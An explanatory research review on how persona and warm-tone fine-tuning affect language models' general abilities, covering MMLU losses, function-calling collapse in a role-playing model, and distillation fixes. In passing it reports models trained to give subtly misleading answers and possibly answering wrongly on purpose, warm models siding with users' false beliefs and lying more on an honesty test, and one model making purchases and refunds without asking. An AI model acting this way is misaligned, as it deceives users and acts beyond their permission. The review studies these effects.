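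### False answers compared with a malicious manner

The misalignment persona combines an unpleasant character with false information, and either could have lowered its scores. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, come close to separating the two. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for three epochs on questions about health, careers or car maintenance. To train an "evil" character, they used 6,000 openly malicious answers per domain, written by GPT-5. For comparison, they trained other copies on an existing set of incorrect advice that had no character.

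Training on incorrect advice lowered MMLU accuracy across subject areas in both models, but they showed almost no malice. Training on the evil character left accuracy almost unchanged, but the models showed malice even in reply to harmless questions.

One training example helps explain the difference. A user asks whether ankle pain after cold showers could be a sign of poor circulation. The evil answer gloats over the user's suffering and recommends letting the problem get worse. But its medical content is mostly right, and it correctly lists poor circulation, inflammation and nerve trouble as possible causes.

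The constitution that Maiya and colleagues wrote for their misalignment persona instead describes an assistant whose information seems plausible but may mislead. As a result, many training answers to ordinary questions were subtly wrong. Both groups trained Llama 3.1 8B, but the openly evil character kept its MMLU score, while the misleading assistant lost 13.5 points.

The most likely explanation is that false content harms knowledge scores more than a malicious manner does. The selfish characters of Lai and colleagues fit this too, since a self-serving decision need not contain a factual error. For a developer, a rude or villainous persona with accurate facts may be safer than a cheerful one whose rewritten answers contain mistakes.

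The evil answers and the incorrect advice should be compared with caution, because they came from different sources and may differ in more than their accuracy. The two groups also used different training methods. Models that give more false answers don't always score much lower on MMLU. The misaligned Qwen of Maiya and colleagues lost 19.1 points on TruthfulQA but only 0.6 on MMLU, so it still had most of its academic knowledge.

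As with the model playing Spartacus, the score alone doesn't show whether the misaligned Llama forgot facts or learned to avoid stating them. Maiya and colleagues suggest that the lower scores may be by design, because the constitution encourages wrong answers. If Llama was answering wrongly on purpose, it didn't do so on every question, since it still scored 41.9% on ARC, well above the roughly 25% expected from guessing.

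Su and colleagues built two other characters that could provide a clearer test. The sycophantic one gives largely sound medical advice mixed with praise. The hallucinating one invents a disease, "Thermal Vascular Dysrhythmia", and prescribes enchanted copper anklets. Both have a strong manner, but only the hallucinating one is full of falsehoods. If the loss on MMLU comes from content rather than manner, it should be far larger for the hallucinating model than for the sycophantic one.

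### Ordinary conversations in the training mix

Developers who worry about forgetting often mix general conversations into their role-play data. Lu and colleagues did this for the same reason, but they didn't test a version without the general conversations, so their results can't show how much the mixing helped.

Cheng, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *PsyMem*, compared two kinds of general data. They extracted 38,962 dialogues from 539 novels and described each character with 26 psychological measures, such as extraversion. Training had two stages, both with LoRA. In the first, the models learned to speak in line with a character's profile. The second added the character's memories and mixed in general conversations, with this objective:

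$$\min_\theta \; 20\,L_{\text{role}}(\theta) + L_{\text{general}}(\theta)$$

$L_{\text{role}}$ is the loss on the novel dialogues and $L_{\text{general}}$ is the loss on the general ones. The factor of 20 makes role-play dominate training, while the second term is meant to help preserve the model's ordinary conversational skills.

In one version, the general conversations stayed as they were. In the other, a language model inferred a psychological profile for each speaker, which turned the same conversations into role-play examples. GPT-4o then judged the trained models' coherence in 500 scenes:

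| Model | Before | Plain general data | General data as role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 99.0 | 82.2 | 95.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 97.4 | 93.4 | 96.2 |

Cheng and colleagues attribute the lower coherence to catastrophic forgetting and conclude that the role-play format reduces it. The 13-point difference for Llama is too large to be sampling error. But the judge rated only role-played dialogue, and Cheng and colleagues report no knowledge, mathematics or coding scores. Plain conversations may have taught the model two conflicting formats, making it less coherent in character without weakening its other skills. More general data did not always help, since the Qwen model's fidelity to its characters peaked with 1,500 converted conversations and was lower with 3,000.

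### Imitating people in experiments

In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained models to imitate human participants in psychology experiments, which is related to persona fine-tuning, although the data are not persona data. The training set has 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. In one experiment, the text describes a small white triangle or a big black square, and the model predicts which key the participant pressed to classify it. They trained fourteen models, from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, for one epoch with LoRA, and computed the loss only on the participants' responses.

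They report a measurable decline in capabilities distant from the training data. This is a warning for anyone training a model on a narrow kind of human behavior, but it is weak evidence about chat personas. The starting models were raw text predictors, and the answers they learned were mostly key presses, with no explanation or working. Participants also make mistakes, and training rewards the model for predicting them. In that respect, the data may resemble incorrect advice more than a ship's captain persona that gets the physics right.

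In their results, eight comparable models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters performed almost equally well on new participants in familiar experiments, with losses between 0.509 and 0.537 per choice. On 18 unfamiliar experiments, the losses ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and the largest model in each family did best. A developer who checks only how well a character speaks could likewise miss large differences on other tasks.

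### What these studies leave untested

| Study | Models | Training | Result on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maiya and colleagues | Three assistants, 4–8B | Preference training, then SFT; LoRA rank 64 | Benign personas: −3.3 to +0.3 on MMLU, about −7 on TruthfulQA for Qwen. Misalignment: up to −19.1 |
| Lu and colleagues | Two raw text predictors, 7–8B | SFT, half on general instructions; full fine-tuning | −4.0 and −0.6 on MMLU, −5.0 and −4.1 on MATH |
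| Lai and colleagues | Two assistants, 7–8B | SFT or preference training; LoRA rank 16 | GSM8K within 1 point; TruthfulQA about −3 for Qwen |
| Su and colleagues | Two assistants, 8B and 14B | SFT, three epochs | Evil character: MMLU almost unchanged. Incorrect advice: MMLU lower |
| Cheng and colleagues | Two assistants, 7–8B | Two-stage SFT; LoRA | Judged dialogue only: coherence −3.4 and −1.2 with role-play general data |
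| Oh and Gobet (not persona data) | Fourteen raw text predictors, 0.1–14B | SFT; LoRA, usually rank 16 | A measurable cost on distant skills |

Coding is the most important omission from the first four rows. Maiya and colleagues recommend adding programming, creative writing and tasks in which a model acts as an agent. A code test would catch failures that multiple-choice questions cannot, because a program has to run. The use of outside software also needs testing, because the role-playing model KuaiRP, discussed in the next section, lost its ability to call functions.

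The persona models in the table all have 14 billion parameters or fewer. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* offers only indirect evidence about much larger models, because its training data were computer code. Its MMLU check, described earlier, found no detectable loss in models of up to 397 billion parameters. The paper also measured how consistently the models answered the same question in the same persona, and that measure fell by 60% on average even after training on harmless, secure code.

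None of the groups that trained personas and ran benchmarks compared the personas with a neutral control. The incorrect-advice models of Su and colleagues come closest, but they changed the content of the answers as well as removing the character. Without a control, the 7-point falls on TruthfulQA could come from the personas, the preference training or the transcripts the models wrote about themselves. The later section on warm and conversational tone covers studies that include a neutral control.

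The choice of personas is also narrow. Maiya and colleagues ran benchmarks on three characters that differ mainly in their values. Their other eight include an impulsive assistant that jumps to conclusions and a remorseful one that downplays its own skills. Both seem more likely than a loving assistant to get a maths problem wrong, and testing them would show whether a persona's habits of thought can lower its scores even when its training answers are accurate.

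## A role-playing model that lost function calling and regained it

Function calling lets a language model operate other software. The developer lists the available functions in the prompt, and the model replies with a structured call such as `open_gate(gate="north")`, which the game or app then executes. Kuaishou, a Chinese video company that also develops games, needs its characters to call functions because parts of the gameplay depend on it. In the *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026), Yipeng Wang, Ziwei Zhang and colleagues at Kuaishou's GameMind Lab describe how persona fine-tuning damaged this ability in Qwen3-8B, and how they produced a role-playing model that could still call functions.

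### Training the characters

The team took 12 characters from a novel and invented 13 more for the same fictional world. Each had one profile for male players and one for female players, which made 50 character prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the characters. Qwen2.5-14B played ten types of player, who wrote in fragments, changed the subject or tried to make the character break its role. Each pairing of prompt and player type had 20 conversations of 5 to 25 turns, about 10,000 in total. The players also asked about the fictional world and got characters to use tools, so function calls were part of the training data.

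The team then applied full fine-tuning to Qwen3-8B for two epochs, with a learning rate of 0.00001 and batches of 64.

They also tried LoRA. By their account, it easily learned the dialogue format, such as how to mark actions and address players of each gender, but learned very little about the fictional world. A higher learning rate added more knowledge but caused obvious overfitting. The report includes no table for this comparison and no function-calling scores for the LoRA models, so it's unclear whether LoRA would have preserved the function-calling ability that full fine-tuning damaged.

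### Two categories behind a collapsed average

The team measured function calling with the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which Patil, Mao and colleagues introduced in 2025. A program compares the structure of the model's call with a reference answer. The benchmark's developers wrote the "non-live" prompts, and users contributed the "live" ones.

Both sets have four categories. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) gives an example of a "parallel" prompt, in which a user wants 20 minutes of Taylor Swift and 15 minutes of Maroon 5 on Spotify. The correct reply contains two calls to the same function. A "multiple" prompt offers several functions but needs only one call.

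The table shows how fine-tuning changed the non-live scores, which are in percent. The last column divides each category's fall by four because the average weights the four categories equally.

| Category | What the prompt requires | Before | After SFT | Points taken off the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | One call to the only function | 75.83 | 71.92 | 1.0 |
| Multiple | Choosing a function, one call | 95.50 | 94.50 | 0.3 |
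| Parallel | Several calls | 93.00 | 0.50 | 23.1 |
| Parallel multiple | Choosing functions, several calls | 89.00 | 0.50 | 22.1 |
| Average | | 88.33 | 41.85 | 46.5 |

The two categories that need several calls account for 45.2 of the 46.5 points, or 97% of the fall. The model was nearly as good as before when one call was enough, but it failed almost every time when the user needed more than one. Someone who saw only the average might wrongly conclude that it had become half as good at calling functions in general.

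The live average fell much less, from 80.24% to 74.54%, although the model scored zero in both live categories that need several calls. That average counts every prompt equally, and the reported percentages are consistent with only 40 of the 1,351 prompts needing more than one call. The same failure therefore lowered the live average by about 2 points and the other average by 45.

BFCL also has "irrelevance" prompts, which offer only functions that don't fit the request, so the model should make no call. On these prompts the score fell from 79.69% to 8.96%, meaning the fine-tuned model called an unsuitable function about nine times out of ten. In a game, an innkeeper run by this model might sell the player a horse when the player had only commented on the weather.

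### A lost skill or a new habit

The report gives only scores for these tests, not the model's replies, so the cause can only be inferred. It would explain most of the pattern if the model had learned to answer any prompt that lists functions with exactly one call. A model with this habit would do well on simple and multiple prompts but fail nearly all parallel and irrelevance prompts. The score of 94.50% on multiple prompts shows that the model could still choose well among several functions.

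The model's low irrelevance score is also evidence against a general breakdown in its output. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) explains that BFCL counts any reply without a readable call as a correct refusal, so a model that produced garbled calls would have scored well on these prompts. Because the role-playing model scored badly, it must have been writing readable calls.

Such a habit probably came from the training dialogues. If the characters usually made one call when they used a tool, and rarely declined to use one, the model would have learned to do the same. The report doesn't give the number of calls the characters made per turn, so this is a guess.

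Experiments with tool-use data, not persona data, show that a small share of the training examples can strongly affect how readily a model calls functions. *Small agents should know what their tools do* reports training Qwen3-4B on about 21,000 examples, some of which contained stock refusals. The trained model answered 374 of 400 simple Python prompts without calling a function, often stating that it had no access to the tool it had just been given. The researchers then removed 1,751 examples with refusals, limited the number of first turns without a call, and trained again from the starting model. Non-live accuracy was 84.8%, up from 31.4% in the first run. But the score on non-live irrelevance prompts was 75.0%, below the starting model's 88.8%, because the model had seen fewer examples of declining.

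Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026) saw a similar shift in *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*. A theorem-proving model had stopped calling tools, so it scored 95.83% on irrelevance. Its score fell to 21.67% after further training on 100 examples that all used a tool.

The role-playing model's habit of making only one call doesn't explain all of its losses. Its score also fell from 83.72% to 72.87% on live simple prompts, which need only one call. That is a drop of 28 prompts out of 258, about three standard errors, so the model had probably become somewhat worse at filling in a single call when ordinary users wrote the request.

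Two checks would help settle the question. One is to tell the model in the prompt to make every call the request needs. The other is to return the result of the first call and see whether the model makes the second call on its next turn. If it does, it can still identify the calls the request needs and has only stopped making them in the same turn.

### Reinforcement learning left the damage in place

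After SFT the characters had three bad habits. Their replies grew longer as a conversation went on, they sometimes broke the rules for marking actions, and they copied their own earlier lines. The team corrected these with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The reward was

$$r = \min(r_{\text{format}},\ r_{\text{length}},\ r_{\text{diversity}})$$

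Each check gave 0 or 1, and a reply scored 1 only if it passed all three. The format check looked at the action markers. The length check allowed 1 to 100 text characters outside the action descriptions. The diversity check compared each sentence with the role-played character's earlier sentences. For each comparison, it divided the number of text-character pairs the two sentences shared by the number of distinct pairs across both. If the result was above 0.4 for any two sentences, the score was 0.

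This improved the habits it targeted. On the game's own characters, the score for suitable length rose from 77.31 to 100, and the diversity score rose from 88.08 to 98.04. Function calling stayed at 0.50% on parallel prompts and 9.00% on irrelevance, because the reward did not depend on making the right number of calls.

### Copying the character into an undamaged model

The team's remedy was distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher model. They trained the original Qwen3-8B, which could still call functions, to imitate the role-playing model that had lost this ability. They didn't repair the damaged model itself, a separate problem that a later section covers.

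In SFT, a model learns from text that someone else wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student learns from its own text, a method that Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) set out in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*. It has three steps:

1. The student receives a prompt $x$ and writes a reply $y$.
2. The teacher reads the same prompt and reply, and gives its own probabilities for the token at each position.
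3. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

For a reply of $T$ tokens, the objective is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D(t)\right]$$

Here $D(t)$ measures how much the two models differ at position $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the prompts and the replies the student generates to them. Kuaishou's team used two versions of $D$, one after the other.

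**The policy-gradient form** looks only at the token $y_t$ that the student actually wrote and gives it a reward. With $p_\theta$ for the student, $q$ for the teacher and $c_t$ for the prompt plus the reply so far, the reward is

$$r_t = \log \frac{q(y_t \mid c_t)}{p_\theta(y_t \mid c_t)}$$

If the student assigns a word a probability of 60% and the teacher assigns it 6%, the reward is −2.3, and training makes the word less likely. If both assign it 60%, the reward is zero, and training doesn't push the probability up or down. The method therefore mostly preserves the student's behavior where the two models already assign similar probabilities.

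It works poorly when the teacher has learned a fact that the student hasn't. Suppose a player asks a character where she was born, and the answer is an invented city. The teacher gives the city's name a probability of 90%, while the student gives it one in a million. The student would have to answer about a million times to write the name once, so in practice it never receives the reward for doing so.

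**The top-k form** avoids this by comparing the models on the teacher's $k$ most likely tokens, whether or not the student wrote them:

$$D_k(t) = \sum_{v \,\in\, \text{top } k \text{ of } q} q(v \mid c_t)\,\log\frac{q(v \mid c_t)}{p_\theta(v \mid c_t)}$$

Kuaishou's team set $k$ to 64. In the example, the city's name adds $0.9 \times \log(0.9/0.000001)$, or about 12.3, to the loss, and training immediately raises the name's probability. The loss includes the name because it is among the teacher's top tokens. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) describes a variant that keeps the student's 16 most likely tokens instead, which would exclude a name the student had never learned.

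The two forms also use different KL divergences. As *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains, the one in the top-k form pushes the student to cover every option to which the teacher gives a high probability, while the one in the policy-gradient form lets the student settle on a single good option. Kuaishou's team found that the top-k form taught the fictional world reliably but tended to overfit and made the role-playing worse. They therefore used the policy-gradient form on all their distillation data for one epoch, to teach format and style, and then the top-k form for two epochs on only the data about the fictional world. The learning rate was 0.000001 in both stages, a tenth of the rate in SFT.

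### Giving less weight to text that has drifted

The student may start a reply in a way the teacher never would. The teacher must then continue text unlike its own, so its probabilities become a less reliable guide. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) also describes this problem, in which the teacher's guidance weakens as the student's text gets longer.

In the second stage, Kuaishou's team reduced the weight of later tokens according to how much the two models had already disagreed:

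$$w_t = \max\Big(0.05,\ \exp\big(-0.1 \textstyle\sum_{s<t} D_k(s)\big)\Big)$$

If the models have agreed so far, the sum is near zero and the weight is near 1. The missed city name adds a disagreement of 12.3, which lowers the weight of later positions to 0.29. The name itself keeps its full weight because the sum covers only earlier positions. The weight reaches its minimum of 0.05 once the sum is about 30. The team then divided the weights by their average, so only their relative sizes matter.

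### What came back

The table shows scores for the 8B model at each stage, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| | Start | SFT | Reinforcement learning | Distillation, stage one | Distillation, stage two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling, overall | 24.83 | 12.53 | 12.55 | 24.83 | 24.78 |
| Parallel | 93.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 93.00 | 93.50 |
| Parallel multiple | 89.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 84.50 | 83.50 |
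| Irrelevance | 79.69 | 8.96 | 9.00 | 81.64 | 81.62 |
| Knowledge of the fictional world | 1.90 | 38.10 | 34.29 | 9.52 | 32.86 |
| Consistency of the game's own characters | 85.14 | 90.92 | 90.61 | 90.12 | 92.08 |

After stage one, the overall function-calling score was exactly the same as at the start. The parallel multiple score was 4.5 points lower, which could be chance, and the irrelevance score was slightly higher. The student played its characters about as consistently as the teacher did, but it had learned little about the fictional world, as one would expect if it never wrote the names it needed to learn.

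Stage two raised the student's knowledge score to 32.86%, close to the teacher's 34.29%. Its function calling barely changed, and it could still make several calls at once. This is the strongest result in the report because, after stage one alone, the student might have kept its skills only because it had learned so little.

The evidence for down-weighting drifted text is much weaker. Kuaishou's team credits it with restoring knowledge of the fictional world, but the 8B model scored 32.86% both with and without it. The 4B model scored 20.00% with it and 17.14% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Consistency on the game's own characters was 2 points higher with down-weighting, which is just under two standard errors across five runs.

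The overall score covers less than its name suggests. In EvalScope's *BFCL-v4* documentation, agentic tasks such as web search count for 40% of the total and conversations of several turns for 30%. The non-live, live and irrelevance scores count for 10% each. For the starting model, those three alone give

$$\frac{88.33 + 80.24 + 79.69}{10} = 24.83$$

which is the whole of the published score. The same sum matches every other stage, so the remaining 70% of the benchmark contributed nothing. The team probably didn't run those tests. Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* package counts any missing category as zero, and *MUA-RL* (2025) reports 11.8% for Qwen3-8B on an earlier version of the conversation tests, so a true score of zero is unlikely. The model therefore regained 24.83 points out of a possible 30, and the result leaves open whether it can still use tools over a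 long conversation, which is how players would use it.

### Why the student did not inherit the fault

The team conclude that the loss of general ability is "reversible". That is true of their pipeline, which ended with a model that had both the character and function calling. But this doesn't show that the damaged model could recover, because the student model had never lost function calling.

It is more surprising that the teacher did not pass on such a strong fault, probably because distillation changes the student only through the prompts it sees. If few of those prompts required several function calls, the teacher would rarely have lowered the student's probability of making a second call. The report doesn't describe the distillation prompts in enough detail to check this. A developer who included many tool-use prompts might copy the fault along with the character, so it would be safer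 to leave those prompts out or use the original model as the teacher for them.

The small learning rate may also have helped. The team didn't try plain SFT at the same rate, so their results don't show how much of the benefit came from distillation and how much from smaller steps.

They also did not try adding the missing cases to the training data, which might be simpler. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, replacing 1,500 examples with ones in which the offered tools did not fit the request raised the irrelevance score from 75.0% to 89.6%, slightly above the starting model's. But in a simulated shop that the model had not trained on, it made 64 purchases, cancellations or refunds without asking the user first, up from 24.

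### How far the result reaches

These results all come from one company, one fictional world and the Qwen3 model family. The team trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters but published function-calling scores only for the larger one, and they had no neutral control.

They also didn't test the models on mathematics, coding or MMLU. They list logical reasoning and instruction following among the abilities that narrow training harms, and conclude that the final models keep the starting model's reasoning, but function calling is the only general skill they measured. The near-total failure on parallel calls therefore doesn't show how the same training affected arithmetic or Python.

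The benefit of the training also depended on the starting model. When the team repeated the experiments with the newer Qwen3.5-9B, they saw no comparable improvement, because that model already played characters consistently. Even with Qwen3-8B, consistency on characters from outside the game rose only from 85.30, for the original model with a prompt limiting the length of its replies, to 86.07 after the whole pipeline. The model improved more in the variety of its replies and its knowledge of the fictional world.

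## Warm and conversational tone: separating the style from the data that carries it

Two research groups trained models on donated ChatGPT conversations rewritten in a warm tone, and they disagree about why the models got worse. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warmth makes models less accurate. Shi and colleagues, replying in October 2026, found losses just as large after training on the conversations in their original tone, and they attribute the losses to the conversations themselves. Both are partly right. Small models lose skills from this kind of training whatever the tone, but that doesn't explain why larger models gave more wrong answers while keeping their MMLU scores. Shi and colleagues trained no models of that size.

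### Errors after warmth training

Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models for ten epochs but tested each one as it was after the second, because the answers barely got warmer after that. They measured warmth with GPT-2, a small older language model, by comparing the probability it assigned to an answer after phrases such as "My friend said" with the probability after phrases such as "The stranger said".

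Ibrahim and colleagues asked the original and warm models 500 questions from each of TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA (medical exam questions), plus 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The warm models' error rates were higher than the originals' by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. In a regression that accounts for differences between models and between question sets, the average rise was 7.43 points. In an example on the project page, most models asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack call the idea a hoax, but a warm one might say it is "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

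In other versions of the questions, the user also mentioned feeling sad or stated a false belief, such as that the capital of France is London. The table shows the change in accuracy for each model, in percentage points, from the preprint by Ibrahim and colleagues. The first four columns of numbers are averages over the four question sets.

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Both | MMLU | GSM8K |
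|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | −0.3 | −13.0 | −5.2 | −15.1 | −8.6 | −1.9 |
| Mistral-Small | −15.1 | −9.2 | −13.4 | −13.9 | 0.0 | −2.7 |
| Qwen-32B | −9.7 | −20.8 | −13.2 | −27.5 | +1.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama-70B | −4.8 | −11.5 | −4.5 | −10.2 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| GPT-4o | −4.1 | −2.3 | −6.8 | −6.9 | −2.1 | +0.8 |

The abstract reports error rates 10 to 30 points higher, but that range describes the bad cases, and the average of 7.43 points is a better guide to an ordinary question. On plain questions, only Mistral-Small lost more than 10 points. The preprint covers 18 versions of the questions for each model, and losses of 10 points or more occurred in about a third of the combinations of model and version, nearly always with Mistral-Small or Qwen-32B. The largest loss was 27.5 points, for Qwen-32B when the user was both sad and wrong.

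Ibrahim and colleagues say that only Llama-8B got worse on the two standard benchmarks, but GPT-4o also fell 2.1 points on MMLU. That drop is small, but it is more than four standard errors on a test of that length, so it is probably real too.

The losses on MMLU don't match the losses on plain questions. Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU and almost nothing on the plain questions, while Mistral-Small lost 15.1 points on the plain questions and nothing on MMLU. If training had simply erased knowledge, both scores should have fallen for each model, especially since MMLU includes medical subjects.

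### The cold control

Any fine-tuning might have raised the error rate, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on a cold version of the same conversations. GPT-4o produced this version by removing the warmth from the warm answers, so it would usually contain any factual mistakes introduced by the first rewriting. Across models and question versions, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above to 13 below those of the originals. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the conditions. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warmth, rather than the training process or the data, probably caused the warm models' extra errors.

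It helps to write down what this comparison removes. Suppose the effects on accuracy simply add up. Let $T$ be the effect of training on these conversations at all, $R$ the effect of having a language model rewrite the answers, and $S$ the effect of the tone. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{warm}} = T + R + S_{\text{warm}} \qquad \Delta_{\text{cold}} = T + R + S_{\text{cold}}$$

and the difference between them is $S_{\text{warm}} - S_{\text{cold}}$. The control shows that the two tones have different effects. It doesn't show that $T$ is zero, because a gain from the cold tone could hide a loss from the training.

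Such a gain is plausible for Llama-70B, whose accuracy on plain questions rose by 7.1 points after cold training. It is much less plausible for Qwen-32B, which lost 1.2 points after cold training and 9.7 after warm training. The conversations could account for the whole 9.7-point loss only if the cold tone raised Qwen-32B's accuracy by 8.5 points.

The control is weaker for GPT-4o, because the cold version used a lower learning rate. OpenAI's service lets customers adjust the rate only through a multiplier, and Ibrahim and colleagues set this multiplier to 0.25 for the warm model and 0.1 for the cold one, whose training was less stable. They trained no cold version of Llama-8B or Mistral-Small, so there is no control for the largest loss on MMLU or the largest loss on plain questions.

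### The same conversations with their original tone

Shi and colleagues added the missing control, ChatGPT's own answers. They prepared three versions of 15,870 conversations from the same collection. The no-tone version keeps the answers as ChatGPT wrote them. The warm version contains answers rewritten with the warmth instructions of Ibrahim and colleagues. The adaptive version is direct on factual and technical questions, firm when the user is mistaken, professional on medical or legal matters, and warm only when someone needs support.

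They trained three models on each version for one epoch with rank-16 LoRA: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model built on Qwen3-8B. The table shows changes from the starting model in percentage points. LogiQA tests logical reasoning and Medical-o1 medical reasoning.

| Test | Llama, no-tone | Llama, warm | Qwen3, no-tone | Qwen3, warm | DeepSeek, no-tone | DeepSeek, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
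| GSM8K | −14 | +2 | +1 | −3 | −27 | −23 |
| LogiQA | 0 | −3 | −6 | −5 | −8 | −1 |
| HumanEval | +1 | +4 | −13 | −13 | −2 | +3 |
| TruthfulQA | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| TriviaQA | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| MedQA | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |
| Medical-o1 | −1 | −2 | −12 | −14 | −10 | −10 |
| Average | −3.9 | −2.4 | −6.7 | −7.7 | −10.6 | −6.7 |

Across all three models, scores fell by an average of 7.0 points after training on the no-tone version, 5.6 on the warm version and 5.2 on the adaptive version, which the table leaves out. Warm training did worse than no-tone training in 8 of the 21 comparisons, better in 10 and equally well in 3. Without the no-tone results, a reader might have blamed warmth for losses that the original answers also caused. For models of this size, trained this way, most of the fall on these tests comes from $T$. Shi and colleagues attribute it to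 distribution shift, discussed in the next section, because the training data are long conversations and the tests are mostly single questions.

This comparison has a flaw of its own, because the no-tone data differ from the warm data in more than tone. A language model rewrote the warm answers, while the no-tone answers are the work of ChatGPT in 2023 or earlier. In the notation above,

$$\Delta_{\text{warm}} - \Delta_{\text{no-tone}} = R + S_{\text{warm}}$$

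If the rewriting also made the old answers clearer or better organised, $R$ would be positive and could cancel out real harm from the warm tone. Training on plain paraphrases from the same rewriting model would show whether this happened, but neither group did that.

There is weak evidence that warm training lowers accuracy where the two studies overlap most. On TriviaQA and the two medical tests, Llama and Qwen3 scored 1 to 4 points lower after warm training than after no-tone training in all six comparisons. Each difference is small enough to be due to chance, and DeepSeek scored 9 points higher on TriviaQA after warm training. The exact-match grading of TriviaQA could also explain some of the difference.

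In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) also trained four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on about 3,000 exchanges with warm, calming answers. All four scored lower on MMLU afterward, by 1.5 to 3.9 points. They ran no neutral control for that test, so the loss could again come from the training itself rather than the warm tone. They also say that warmth training makes models worse at keeping to a multiple-choice format. This could explain part of Llama-8B's 8.6-point fall, because Ibrahim and colleagues used a pattern-matching program to find the chosen letter in the model's text.

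### Tests that could miss the effect

Llama's 14-point loss on GSM8K is the hardest loss in the reply to interpret, because the starting score of 39% depends heavily on the prompt. Ibrahim and colleagues measured 77.1% for the same model when they asked it to reason step by step, while Shi and colleagues asked for a structured response with only a number as the final answer. Adding an irrelevant emotional sentence also raised the starting model's score, from 44% to 55% on a sample of 200 problems. The 2-point gain after warm training therefore deserves as little weight as the 14-point loss.

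DeepSeek's 27-point fall is more serious because the model started at 82%. It normally writes out long reasoning before it answers, and ChatGPT's old answers contain no such reasoning, so training on them may have taught it to answer too soon. In that case, the fall would reflect a change in habit. The main finding of the reply doesn't depend on GSM8K. Without it, the average loss is 6.0 points for the no-tone version and 5.2 for the warm one.

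Some of the other differences are within the noise. The untrained Llama scored 59% on MedQA in one of the reply's tables and 55% in another, and that gap is larger than either drop in MedQA score after training.

The reply is less convincing as a refutation because its tests differ from the ones on which warm models did badly. Ibrahim and colleagues asked for free-text answers to TruthfulQA and MedQA, while Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions, which leave no room to console the user or be vague. Four of the five models in the first study also did well or fairly well on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Llama-3.1-8B is the only model in both studies, and both found almost no loss in it on plain questions.

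The system prompt may also have hidden some of the effect. Except on MedQA, the starting Llama's scores in the training experiment are the same as its scores with a prompt that asks for accuracy and forbids emotional language. Shi and colleagues say they used this prompt to test their reinforcement learning model. If they also used it for the warm models, they were telling those models to avoid the behavior they were studying. The prompt can't have suppressed the warmth completely, since warm training still raised Llama's score for empathy in counselling from 3.5 to 4.3 out of 5.

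Their sycophancy test had little room to show an increase, because the starting models already sided with the user 94% to 96% of the time. The test asks for opinions on philosophy, politics and language research after the user has stated a view. It contains no false statements for the model to correct, whereas the warm models in the first study had to contradict users who were factually wrong.

### Data matched to the tests

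If the harm comes from the mismatch between conversations and tests, training data closer to the tests should reduce it. Shi and colleagues tested this with 4,803 examples, including problems from the training sets of GSM8K, LogiQA and MedQA, as well as medical reasoning questions, legal questions and requests for emotional support. GPT-4o wrote two sets of answers to the same prompts, one warm throughout and one with the tone adapted to the subject.

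The losses were much smaller across the same seven tests and three models, averaging 0.7 points with the warm version and 1.6 with the adaptive version, compared with 5.6 and 5.2 for the conversations. DeepSeek kept its GSM8K score of 82% with both versions. One exception was Llama's coding score, which fell by 11 points with the adaptive version but rose by 7 with the warm one.

Shi and colleagues credit the match between training data and tests, and they stress that the new dataset was much smaller. But the smaller size could also explain the result. With a batch size of 32 and one epoch in both cases, training took about 150 steps on the matched data and about 496 on the conversations, so the weights had less opportunity to change on the matched data. The answers in the matched data also came from GPT-4o instead of an older ChatGPT.

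The dataset contained nothing from TriviaQA, HumanEval or TruthfulQA, so if practice on similar questions had protected the models, scores on these tests should have fallen as before. Instead, they fell by 0.2 points on average with the warm version, compared with 4.8 after warm training on the conversations. A direct match between training and test questions can't explain that, but shorter training or better answers could. Shi and colleagues could have tested which mattered by training on 4,803 of the original conversations, or by having a plain-toned writer answer the matched prompts as a control, but they did neither.

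The matched data allow a cleaner test of tone than the conversations, because GPT-4o wrote both sets of answers to identical prompts. On the seven tests of ability, the uniformly warm version did slightly better than the adaptive one. But the warm models were honest less often than the adaptive ones on MASK, which asks for things like a persuasive article claiming that the moon landing was a hoax, and checks whether the model contradicts its own beliefs. The gap was 15 points for Llama, 29 for Qwen3 and 7 for DeepSeek. With 125 questions, the first two gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

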